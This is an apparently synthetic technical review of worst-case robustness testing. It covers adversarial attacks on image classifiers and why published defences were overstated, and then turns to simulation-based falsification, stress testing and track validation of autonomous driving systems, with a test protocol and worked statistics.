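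Researchers had mostly tested networks with built-in spatial invariance on random transformations rather than the worst ones. Yang and colleagues used a grid search to find the worst transformations for three such designs. With standard training on SVHN, the network with built-in quarter turns and reflections had an accuracy of 25.12% under these transformations. A spatial transformer, which learns to straighten a picture before classifying it, had 36.68%. A later design, the equivariant transformer, had 13.15%, lower than an ordinary network's 18.85%.

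Adding random rotations to the training data raised these figures to 79–85%, compared with 82.60% for an ordinary network. The data therefore mattered much more than the design.

Yang and colleagues also built a two-stage system, in which one network predicts the rotation and shift, a program corrects the picture, and another network classifies the result. One version reached a grid accuracy of 83.05% on CIFAR-10, higher than any of their single networks. But that version subtracted the predicted transformation from the attacker's and applied only the difference to the original picture, which a deployed system would not have. When the program corrected the transformed picture instead, accuracy fell to 44.88%.

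Part of this drop occurs because transforming a picture twice crops more of it and adds more blank space, so a better correction step might recover some accuracy. But no improvement in the search would have revealed the problem with the 83.05% figure. The test has to give the system the same input it would receive in use.

### The history of broken defences

Most of what is known about overstated robustness comes from work on pixel noise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on making gradients useless to an attacker. New attacks that got around this reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other. Adversarial training with PGD did not disable gradients in this way, and it kept 47% accuracy on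 CIFAR-10.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways that a defence can spoil gradients. A non-differentiable or numerically unstable step gives missing or wrong gradients, a randomized step gives noisy ones, and a very long computation makes them vanish or explode. For missing gradients, they introduce backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real system forwards but calculates gradients using a differentiable substitute. For randomized systems, they average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

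They also list five warning signs of spoiled gradients:

- One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that use no gradients beat attacks that do.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't make attacks more successful.

These signs need reinterpreting when the perturbation has only a few parameters. Random sampling beats gradient ascent on rotations even when the network has no defence, so this result shows that the gradient attack is weak, not that a defence has spoiled the gradients. The sign about unlimited attacks doesn't apply either, because unlimited pixel noise can replace a picture with a different one, but a network may correctly classify a ball at every angle. A version of the last sign is still useful. A wider range of angles includes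 the narrower one, so if measured accuracy rises when the range widens, the search has missed failures.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that researchers had begun to treat a checklist of warning signs as a sufficient test for gradient obfuscation, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network. They argue that the signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still obfuscate gradients.

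By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against attacks designed specifically for them, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke all thirteen defences they selected from recent conferences. They used only known techniques and concluded that the problem was how researchers tested defences rather than a lack of tools.

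The k-Winners-Take-All defence proved much less robust than first reported. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the picture can change which outputs survive and make the loss jump. Its designers tested it against attacks of 20 to 40 gradient steps and reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around a few pictures and found that it was flat between sudden jumps, so the gradient at one point gave little information about the loss nearby. They then estimated an average slope from 20,000 random changes around the picture and took 100 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

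Adding this defence seems to have removed almost all the benefit of adversarial training, which alone kept 47% accuracy in the tests by Athalye and colleagues. This is probably because the attack used in training couldn't find damaging examples either. In the rotation experiment, by contrast, a weak solver still produced a fairly robust network. Random rotations are useful training examples even without a search, as the 58.29% for one random draw shows, but random pixel noise seldom causes mistakes and so is probably much less useful.

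AutoAttack made testing against pixel noise more uniform. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced it as a combination of two versions of PGD and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, with no settings for the tester to choose. Some of the attacks fail badly on some networks, but in the paper's experiments at least one always worked well. AutoAttack counts the network as failing on a picture if any of the four attacks fools it, as Goodfellow recommends.

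RobustBench, a public leaderboard for such defences, lists their accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). This is a sensible way to report an upper bound that later work may lower. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of attacks can be enough, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. As of May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and attacks that break them.

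### Random transformations as a defence

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence proposed in 2019, applies a random set of changes, such as noise, zooming and JPEG compression, to each picture before classifying it. The order and strength of the changes are also random. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that BaRT's designers tested it with gradient attacks, including a combination of BPDA and EOT, but not with attacks that lack access to the model.

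Here the defender draws the transformation parameters r, and the attacker adds pixel noise η that has to work for most draws. The attacker therefore maximizes an average over r:

$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[L\big(f_\theta(T(x+\eta;r)),\,y\big)\big]$$

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and attacked it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories. Each attack took 40 steps, and only the method for calculating gradients differed:

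| Gradient method | All transformations | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 87.43% |
| BPDA with trained substitute networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Treating each transformation as if it did nothing | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.24% | 26.06% |

Attacking BaRT through trained substitutes for its transformations doubled its apparent robustness. These attacks did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations when computing gradients. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of a substitute network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the network can't reproduce a crop that moves pixels much farther across a 224-pixel image. The substitutes were also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they were applied to images that other transformations had already changed.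 When an attack chains several substitutes, one bad approximation can spoil the whole gradient.

The differentiable substitute for the solver in the runway tests carries a similar risk, because its gradients may be poor even if its outputs match the real solver's on average.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type that they could, using only differentiable transformations and tuning their settings with Bayesian optimization. They attacked it with the usual EOT method, with AutoAttack and with a new attack:

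| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Usual EOT attack | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The new attack averages the network's scores over several random draws, then maximizes the highest-scoring wrong label's lead over the correct one. It also gives more weight to the less noisy parts of the gradient and combines several kinds of momentum. Each of these changes makes the attack stronger. Without momentum, the attack reduced accuracy on Imagenette only to 51%, and with the improved momentum but the usual loss, it reduced accuracy to 23%.

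AutoAttack is a standard test that can be highly reliable on ordinary networks, but it did badly here because it usually stops at the first mistake. On an ordinary network, one mistake proves that the perturbation works. On a randomized network, it may be due to a lucky draw, so the attacker needs a perturbation that causes mistakes on most draws.

The new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off, whereas ten steps of PGD come close to the best known result on ordinary networks. The 25.24% accuracy measured for BaRT after 40 steps is therefore probably still too high. The attack progresses slowly because its gradients are noisy. For a smooth convex problem, the error due to noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t steps, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

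A slow attack also makes adversarial training difficult. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defence with 50 steps of their attack, accuracy on Imagenette rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.91% to 41.30%, below the 45.30% for PGD training without random transformations. They suggest that training with 1,000 steps might produce a robust Imagenette model, but this required too much computation to try.

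### Recent tests of shifts and combined changes

AutoAttack changes each pixel separately, so it says little about robustness to rotations or colour changes. The leaderboard in *CARBEN* (2022), a benchmark for combined changes, shows how much this matters. These are two of its entries, both ResNet50 networks:

| Training | Unchanged | AutoAttack | Combined changes without pixel noise | Combined changes with pixel noise |
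|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 62.42% | 28.94% | 8.95% | 3.13% |
| Combined changes | 59.96% | 20.94% | 36.21% | 11.65% |

The network trained on combined changes learned from examples made by the attack in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. The benchmark probably uses much the same attack, so the last two columns may favour this network. Its 27-point lead without pixel noise is large enough that some of it would probably remain in a better test. Sampling the five parameters and 120 possible orders at random would be a simple check.

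*Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026) reports an adversarially trained model with higher accuracy on attacked pictures than on unchanged ones. The researchers point out that this is a special case, because the attack came from the same simpler stand-in model that had supplied the training examples. If an attacker is allowed to leave pictures unchanged, higher accuracy under attack shows that the attack missed some of the model's errors.

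*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) tests image classifiers that are invariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge return at the opposite one. It also attacks them with cropped shifts and shifts by a fraction of a pixel, which are closer to what a moving camera produces. The built-in invariance doesn't cover these shifts exactly, because cropping loses part of the picture and fractional shifts blend pixels. A proof or perfect score for cyclic shifts would therefore be weak evidence of robustness to ordinary ones.

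*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) found that optimized attacks on satellite-image models revealed failures that simple disturbances did not reveal. It also warns that a model isn't secure just because attacks computed on other models seldom work on it.

None of these studies uses an unrelated search to retest a published claim about rotations or combined changes, as Athalye and colleagues did for pixel noise. The 2019 comparison by Yang and colleagues still seems to be the most direct evidence for changes with few parameters.

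### A test protocol

A tester with a fast classifier and a few parameters can guard against most of these errors:

1. Use at least one solver that works differently from the one used in training. For a network trained with gradient steps, this could be random sampling or a grid. For one trained on worst-of-k examples, it could be a grid or DIRECT.
2. Pool the failures. A picture counts as robust only if no solver finds a mistake on it, and the unchanged picture should be among the settings tested.
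3. Give random search as many queries as the most elaborate solver, or as much time. If random search finds just as many failures, the elaborate method adds nothing, and its failure to find a mistake is weak evidence of robustness.
4. Plot accuracy against the number of queries, and keep searching until several doublings in a row produce almost no further drop.
5. Halve the grid steps on a random subset of the pictures, to estimate how many failures lie between the original grid points.
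6. Try to certify the pictures that survive, since no amount of unsuccessful searching can prove that a picture has no failures.

Pooling can overstate an attack's success against randomized models. Tramèr and colleagues found that one defence misclassified unchanged pictures 5% to 10% of the time by chance. With an error rate of 5%, 100 queries would produce at least one mistake on 99.4% of pictures, even if the attack did nothing. The tester should therefore repeat each setting that caused a mistake, using new random draws, and count it only if its error rate exceeds an agreed threshold.

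Random search is worth running even after a grid search. Suppose a picture fails in a region that spans a tenth of each parameter's range, which is 6° of rotation and 0.6 pixels of shift in each direction. This region covers 0.1% of Δ. The grid of 775 settings has shifts 1.5 pixels apart, so if the region is equally likely to lie anywhere in Δ, the grid finds it about 11% of the time. The chance that 775 random draws find it is 54%.

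A tester can roughly correct the original accuracy by running the finer grid on a few hundred pictures. If seven out of 500 pictures pass the original grid but fail the finer one, the original accuracy is about 1.4 points too high, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.9 points.

### When a curve only looks level

Suppose that 60% of the pictures never fail, 20% fail on a fifth of Δ, and 20% fail on 0.1% of Δ. Robust accuracy is then 60%. The expected accuracy under worst-of-k is

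$$0.6+0.2\,(0.8)^k+0.2\,(0.999)^k$$

| Draws per picture | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% |
| 20 | 79.8% |
| 50 | 79.0% |
| 100 | 78.1% |
| 400 | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | 67.4% |
| 3,000 | 61.0% |

Accuracy falls by 16 points in the first 20 draws and by less than 2 points in the next 80. A tester who stopped at 100 draws might think the curve had levelled off near 78%, which is 18 points too high. By then, the search has found nearly all the common failures, but it has only a 9.5% chance of finding a picture that fails on 0.1% of Δ.

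Plotting the number of draws on a logarithmic scale helps because each doubling takes up the same width. Accuracy falls by 0.9 points between 50 and 100 draws, 1.7 between 100 and 200, and 3.0 between 200 and 400, so the curve gets steeper where it seemed to level off. Even this plot can't show failures that are much rarer than the search can detect, so a tester should also report that detection limit. For 100 draws and 95% confidence, the limit is a failing region of about 3% of Δ.

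The whole test is feasible for small images. Running the grid and 775 random draws on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 15.5 million queries, and running a grid with half the step size on 500 images adds about 2.5 million. At 1,000 images per second, the total takes about five hours. It uses roughly a third of the forward passes that Yang and colleagues needed to train one network on worst-of-10 examples. The tester can save more time by running each new solver only on images that no earlier solver has made the network misclassify, but a fair comparison of two solvers requires running both on the same images.

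## Simulation tests of autonomous systems as worst-case search

Testing an autonomous system in simulation also means searching for the scenario parameters that make a fixed system perform worst, but the tester can run far fewer queries. A fast image classifier can process a thousand queries per second, while a realistic driving simulator takes between tens of seconds and several minutes per scenario (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026, *SimFusion*). A failure in the simulator also may not happen on the road.

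### Scoring a simulated run

Falsification starts with a requirement, such as "never come within 2 metres of the car ahead". A simulator turns scenario parameters into a trajectory, and software checks whether the trajectory meets the requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding any disturbance whose trajectory breaks the requirement. This is easier than finding the worst case, since the search can stop at the first failure.

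A yes-or-no verdict gives a search nothing to climb, so most tools compute a signed margin, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it breaks it. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, and each of its formulas comes with a rule for the margin (the literature calls it robustness):

| Requirement | Margin |
|---|---|
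| The gap d is above 2 m at time t | d(t) − 2 |
| A always holds during an interval | Lowest margin of A in the interval |
| A holds at some time during an interval | Highest margin of A in the interval |
| A and B | Lower of the two margins |
| A or B | Higher of the two margins |
| Not A | Minus the margin of A |

For a gap that must stay above 2 metres for 20 seconds, the margin is

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 20}\big(d(t)-2\big)$$

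If the gap shrinks from 25 metres to a minimum of 3.4 metres, the margin is 3.4 − 2 = 1.4 metres. If the car ahead brakes harder and the gap falls to 1.5 metres, the margin is −0.5 metres and the search has found a failure. The negative of the margin serves as the loss.

Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. By the rules above, the margin at each moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. Two aircraft 300 feet apart horizontally and 180 feet vertically have a margin of 80 feet.

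When a requirement mixes units, the quantity with larger numbers can hide changes in the other. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly competition between falsification tools. One of the competition's requirements says that if a car's engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, its speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The margin is the higher of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak car speed. At peaks of 3,400 and 30, these are 400 and 5, so the margin is 400. Raising the car's peak speed to 34 brings the system closer to a failure but leaves the margin at 400. ForeSee, a competing tool, works around this by choosing one part of the formula at a time and optimizing that part alone.

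### Where the score jumps

Suppose a pedestrian starts to cross the road a set time after a car moves off, and the car must stay at least 2.5 metres away. With a delay of 10.0 seconds, the car waits, and the smallest distance is 6 metres. With a delay of 10.1 seconds, the car's planner switches to going first, and the smallest distance falls to 2.2 metres. The margin drops from 3.5 metres to −0.3, and a tester could not predict this drop from the margins at shorter delays.

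Narrow misses can have a similar effect. The smallest gap between two cars changes gradually as a miss turns into a collision, but the impact speed can jump from zero when they miss by a centimetre to 40 km/h when they touch. A collision also changes the rest of the run, because a car that crashes never reaches the next junction, where it might have run a red light.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) mapped the margin for real driving software, Apollo 3.5 (January 2019). The simulated car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The simulations varied three parameters: the delay before the pedestrian started (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). About 2% of 1,294 simulations violated the requirement. Most of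 these failures were in one cluster and others occurred at long delays, but the researchers saw no simple relation between the parameters and collisions.

### Searching over sequences

A driver's inputs vary over time, so a test has to turn them into a finite list of numbers, usually by holding each input constant for a few seconds before letting it change. In one competition model, the first of five cars has a throttle input and a brake input with 20 constant segments each, which makes 40 parameters. A grid with only three values per parameter would have about 10¹⁹ points. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run, which Corso and colleagues call the biggest drawback of optimizing a whole sequence at once.

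S-TaLiRo and Breach, two long-established toolboxes, take that approach anyway. The user supplies a model, a formula and the number of segments, and the software then alternates between simulating a sequence, computing its margin and choosing the next sequence. Several newer tools build on them. One common optimizer is simulated annealing, which changes the current sequence at random and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that raises the margin by Δρ with probability

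$$\exp(-\beta\,\Delta\rho)$$

With β = 2, the search accepts a change that makes the system safer by 0.5 about 37% of the time. Accepting some of these changes lets it leave a poor local optimum.

Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with random elements, such as a pedestrian whose starting delay is uniform between 7 and 15 seconds. VerifAI samples scenes from a Scenic program, simulates them and stores the safe and unsafe ones in separate tables. It also offers global optimizers, but Fremont and colleagues found failures by sampling.

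Bayesian optimization can handle randomness in the simulator, where the same parameters give a different margin on each run. ConBO-LS, a Bayesian method in the competition, searches for violations of all of a model's requirements at once, so one simulation can provide information about several of them. Part-X fits separate statistical models to different regions of Δ, which lets it handle jumps in the margin between regions.

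All these methods choose the whole sequence in advance. A tree search builds it step by step and can return to a promising moment, such as just after the pedestrian hesitates, to try different continuations. This avoids simulating the beginning again, but only if the simulator can restore an earlier state exactly. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks the next disturbance based on the current state of the traffic. Corso and colleagues consider reinforcement learning better suited to long runs and random environments, but warn that it may need many simulations and its training can be brittle.

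### Worst case, most likely failure and probability of failure

An engineer should often fix a more common failure before the worst case. A car ahead that stops dead on a motorway may give the most negative margin, but ordinary hard braking on a wet road may cause a milder crash thousands of times as often.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It needs a probability model of the disturbances, p(x_t | s_t), where x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation. Written as a reward for the searcher, the score at each step is

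$$R_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system has failed}\\ -\lambda & \text{if time has run out without a failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence. If λ is large enough, any failure scores higher than any safe run, and the most likely failure has the highest total. The search can use tree search or reinforcement learning.

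Suppose a run has ten steps, with an independent standard normal disturbance at each. One failure needs two disturbances of 4 standard deviations and none at the other steps. Another needs a disturbance of 1 standard deviation at every step. Their log-likelihoods are −16 and −5, leaving out a constant that both share. The second is therefore about 60,000 (e¹¹) times as likely, and adaptive stress testing should rank it higher even if the first has a much worse margin.

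*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft, lists testing these systems among the method's first uses. Researchers have since applied the method to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

Many less likely failure sequences may together carry more risk than the most likely one, so finding the most likely failure does not give the total probability of failure. Plain sampling can estimate that total but needs many runs when failures are rare. For example, a system that fails whenever one standard normal disturbance exceeds 4 fails about once in 31,600 runs. Estimating that rate with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 3.2 million runs.

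Importance sampling draws from another distribution q, under which failures are more common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

If q is a normal distribution centred on 4, half of the runs fail, and a failure at exactly 4 counts as 0.0003 of a failure. About 450 runs then give the same precision as 3.2 million.

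This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails below −4, which doubles the true risk. Draws centred on 4 almost never land there, so the estimate comes out at half the true value and its standard error still looks small. Corso and colleagues mention large weights as a sign of a badly chosen q, but the tester would almost never see one here. They also list combining the weighted runs with some plain samples as a remedy, but this helps only if there are enough plain samples to include a rare failure.

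### How often random search keeps up

The competition gives the broadest comparison. Eight tools took part in 2026, with ten trials for each requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. The organizers also report results for uniform random sampling. When the rules fixed the form of the inputs, random sampling was tried on 22 requirements and found violations of 15 in all ten trials, three in some trials and four in none. When the tools could choose the form, it was tried on 18 requirements and found violations of 12 in all ten trials, four in some and two in none.

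The next table gives the number of successful trials out of ten for four methods under the fixed form of input, with the average number of simulations in the successful trials:

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed limit for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (22) | 7 (52) | 10 (14) |
| Car speed limit at low engine speed, 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (252) | 6 (782) |
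| All four gaps in a line of five cars | 6 (397) | 8 (231) | 10 (102) | 10 (244) |
| Last gap in the line, sustained for 5 s | 0 | 0 | 8 (523) | 1 (1,387) |
| Fuel mixture after a throttle jump | 0 | 10 (6) | 10 (3) | 10 (102) |

Random sampling does well in the first two rows, and optimization clearly helps in the next two. The last row is odd because ForeSee needed fewer than three simulations on average. That is too few for an optimizer to have learned much, so 15,000 random draws should have found failures too. Either ForeSee starts from unusually good points or the random trials used a different set-up. The count of four requirements for which random sampling found no failures may be too high.

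Khandait and colleagues name no winner, partly because the tools are hard to compare directly. ConBO-LS divides its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, which puts it at a disadvantage. ATheNA has an advantage because it combines the automatic margin with a score that its developers wrote for each requirement after studying the model. A tester with an unfamiliar system would have to do that work first. The organizers also replay the reported inputs where their software allows it. For the fuel-mixture requirement, they confirmed only eight of the ten failures reported by FlexiFal, another tool.

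A replication in a realistic driving simulator shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. MORLOT, published in 2023, uses reinforcement learning to steer another car, a pedestrian and the weather towards breaking six requirements at once, and its developers reported that it beat random search. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the test with 20 four-hour runs per method on each of three routes in CARLA, a widely used simulator. The table shows the average number of violations per run:

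| Route | MORLOT | Random, collisions from sensors | Random, collisions from distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The difference between the last two columns comes from one software setting that the original documentation did not mention. With the default value, random search counted a collision only if the computed distance reached zero, but in most collisions the distance stopped just above zero. MORLOT avoided this problem because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor registered contact. When both methods used sensors, their results were statistically indistinguishable.

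Giamattei and colleagues then built a new learner that had a single objective and used a neural network instead of MORLOT's table of states. It found an effective policy in most scenarios and significantly outperformed random search. So reinforcement learning can help, but MORLOT's apparent advantage came from how the test counted collisions.

Random search was therefore competitive on about two thirds of the competition's requirements and competitive with MORLOT on all three routes, but the requirements it failed on may be the important ones.

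Some recent work tries to make each hour of simulation go further. Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026), in *Drivora*, present an open tool that runs evolutionary searches over CARLA scenarios and executes many simulations in parallel. SimFusion combines a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, realistic one:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether they agree on pass or fail.
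2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario parameters.
3. During the search, send a scenario to the fast simulator if the classifier is confident that the two agree, and to the slow one otherwise.

Sorokin and colleagues tested this on two driving systems and three scenarios, with budgets of 2.5 to 6 hours and six runs per method. On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed in the slow simulator as a search that used only that simulator, with 31% fewer slow runs. It found 1.6 times as many as a search that used a learned approximation to skip simulations. It achieved these gains even though the fast simulator was only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slow one. All the methods used the same evolutionary search, so the results support mixing simulators but don't show whether evolutionary search beats random sampling.

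### From the simulator to the test track

A simplified simulator can produce false failures and miss real ones. In SimFusion's emergency-braking scenario, the fast simulator gives the car perfect knowledge of obstacles and uses a simple model of its motion, while the slow one simulates laser sensors and the physics of the vehicle. Failures that occur only in the fast simulator waste effort, but those that occur only in the slow one are more serious because a search in the fast simulator would miss them. The slow simulator is also only a model, so it can be wrong about how a real car would behave.

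Fremont and colleagues took the further step of repeating simulated cases with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track in California. They chose two cases that had failed in simulation (F), three that had passed but lay close to failures (M) and two that had passed with only safe cases around them (S). A run is unsafe if the distance between the centre of the car and the pedestrian falls to 2.5 metres or less:

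| Case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

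Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, 14 stayed safe (93.3%). The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which cases to test on the track. However, 62.5% is a very rough estimate of how often simulated failures reproduce, because the eight runs cover only two cases in one cluster. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 24% to 91%. The researchers left out the failures at long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

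M3 had the second-largest distance in simulation, so a tester who went by distance alone would have ranked it among the safest. Fremont and colleagues chose it because it lay near failing cases, and on the track it produced a near-collision. When the score can jump between neighbouring settings, the results at those settings are a better warning than the distance.

Some of the mismatch came from the equipment. A person had to trigger the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight uphill slope. The simulator was deterministic, but the driving software was not, and five simulations with identical settings gave five different trajectories. A single pass at one setting is therefore weak evidence, and a tester should repeat runs near a failure to estimate how often the system fails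 there.

In four of the six unsafe track runs, replays pointed to a planning error, in which Apollo often switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Simulated failures can therefore help engineers find real faults, even when the exact trajectory doesn't reproduce. But setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, so only a few simulated failures can be checked this way.

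### Implausible scenarios and unavoidable crashes

If Δ allows other cars to swerve into the tested car at any moment, a strong search will find such a collision first, which is weak evidence about the quality of the driving software.

The search can penalize unlikely disturbances, as adaptive stress testing does, or disturbances that break a set of rules. Corso and colleagues cite work from 2019 that used a rule-based penalty to make hostile simulated drivers obey traffic law. Either penalty can hide real dangers, because people do break traffic laws and a probability model can underestimate how likely a disturbance is. If the model makes a child running into the road a thousand times too unlikely, a search for the most likely failure will rank that scenario far too low, and an estimate of the failure probability will count it at a thousandth of its true weight.

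Unavoidable crashes need different treatment because they can be plausible. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared from 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision. The tester can account for this with a requirement such as "if the pedestrian steps out at least 15 metres ahead, the car must not touch them". By the rules for margins, a pedestrian who appears at 10 metres then gives a margin of at least 5, which steers the search towards crashes that the car could have avoided.

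The 15-metre limit matters because a limit that is too generous to the car also excludes avoidable crashes. A more direct check is to rerun each failure with an ideal emergency brake in place of the tested system, and list the crash separately if the ideal brake can't prevent it either. The tester shouldn't discard these cases. In the example, full braking reduces the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 21, so a system that doesn't brake at all still has a serious fault.

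### Training on the failures

The failures that a search finds can become training data. This is adversarial training with a simulator in the inner maximization, but simulator queries are slow, so it is hard to repeat the search after every model update. Scenic programs can also generate training data by producing many variations of one rare scene, such as a broken-down car blocking the road.

Fremont and colleagues, Giamattei and colleagues, and Sorokin and colleagues all tested fixed driving systems, so we can't tell from their results whether retraining would have removed the failures or moved them elsewhere. The closest evidence with a fresh search comes from Andam and colleagues, who attacked simulated walking and running bodies. Their newly trained attackers still found severe failures in an adversarially trained agent.

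Replaying the stored failures is a poor test of a retrained system. Suppose a planner fails when the pedestrian starts after 10 to 12 seconds, and retraining shifts the failures to starts after 12 to 14 seconds. The retrained system then passes nearly every stored case but is no safer. A new search over all of Δ could find the new failures, and the original system should go through the same search for comparison.

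### When the search finds nothing

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* states that stress tests and estimates of failure probability do not cover every scenario, so they provide no guarantees about the system. For example, one of the competition's requirements is that a car with an automatic gearbox must stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. Random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA each found no violation in ten trials. A tester using all three methods could have run up to 45,000 simulations and concluded that the car was safe.

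GLLMPro broke the requirement in its first simulation in all ten trials. It uses GPT-5, a large language model, to propose inputs, and its prompts include signal names such as "throttle" and "brake". The input that breaks the requirement is probably full throttle with no braking. GPT-5 may have used general knowledge of cars, or its training data may have included this benchmark, which is more than ten years old. If the benchmark was in the training data, this result is weak evidence of how well GLLMPro would do on a new system.

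After 15,000 random draws with no failure, one can still be 95% confident that less than 0.02% of inputs from the same distribution fail. But in that distribution the throttle position changes every few seconds, so the pedal is hardly ever held down for 20 seconds, which a real driver might do. A failure can therefore be common on the road even if its probability in the simulator is low.

Such claims also require more runs as the required probability falls. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about 3 million random runs without a failure, or 5.7 years on a single machine at one minute per run. Corso and colleagues give Hoeffding's inequality for this case, but it overstates the number of runs needed. For a limit of one in a thousand, it gives 1.84 million runs, while the exact calculation gives 2,995. Neither method applies to an optimizer's queries,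 because each query depends on earlier results.

Part-X is designed to bound the share of Δ that fails, using an adaptive search. Its results in the competition call for caution. For a requirement on how long the gearbox stays in second gear, its 95% interval for the failing share was zero to zero, although Part-X found failures in all ten trials. Random sampling needed 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that about 1.4% of inputs fail. For the last gap in the line of cars, the interval was again zero to zero, but ForeSee found failures in eight of ten trials. The intervals depend on fitted statistical models, so they can be wrong if those models are inaccurate.

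A formal proof would remove the uncertainty about the simulated system, but this approach rarely scales to complete driving software, and the proof would hold only for the simulator's model of the world. Applying it to the road also requires a limit on how far a real trajectory can stray from the simulated one. Fremont and colleagues measured this gap as the worst mismatch in position or timing and found values of about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. With errors that large, even a proof that the simulated car always stays 2.5 metres from the pedestrian would not rule out a collision on the track.
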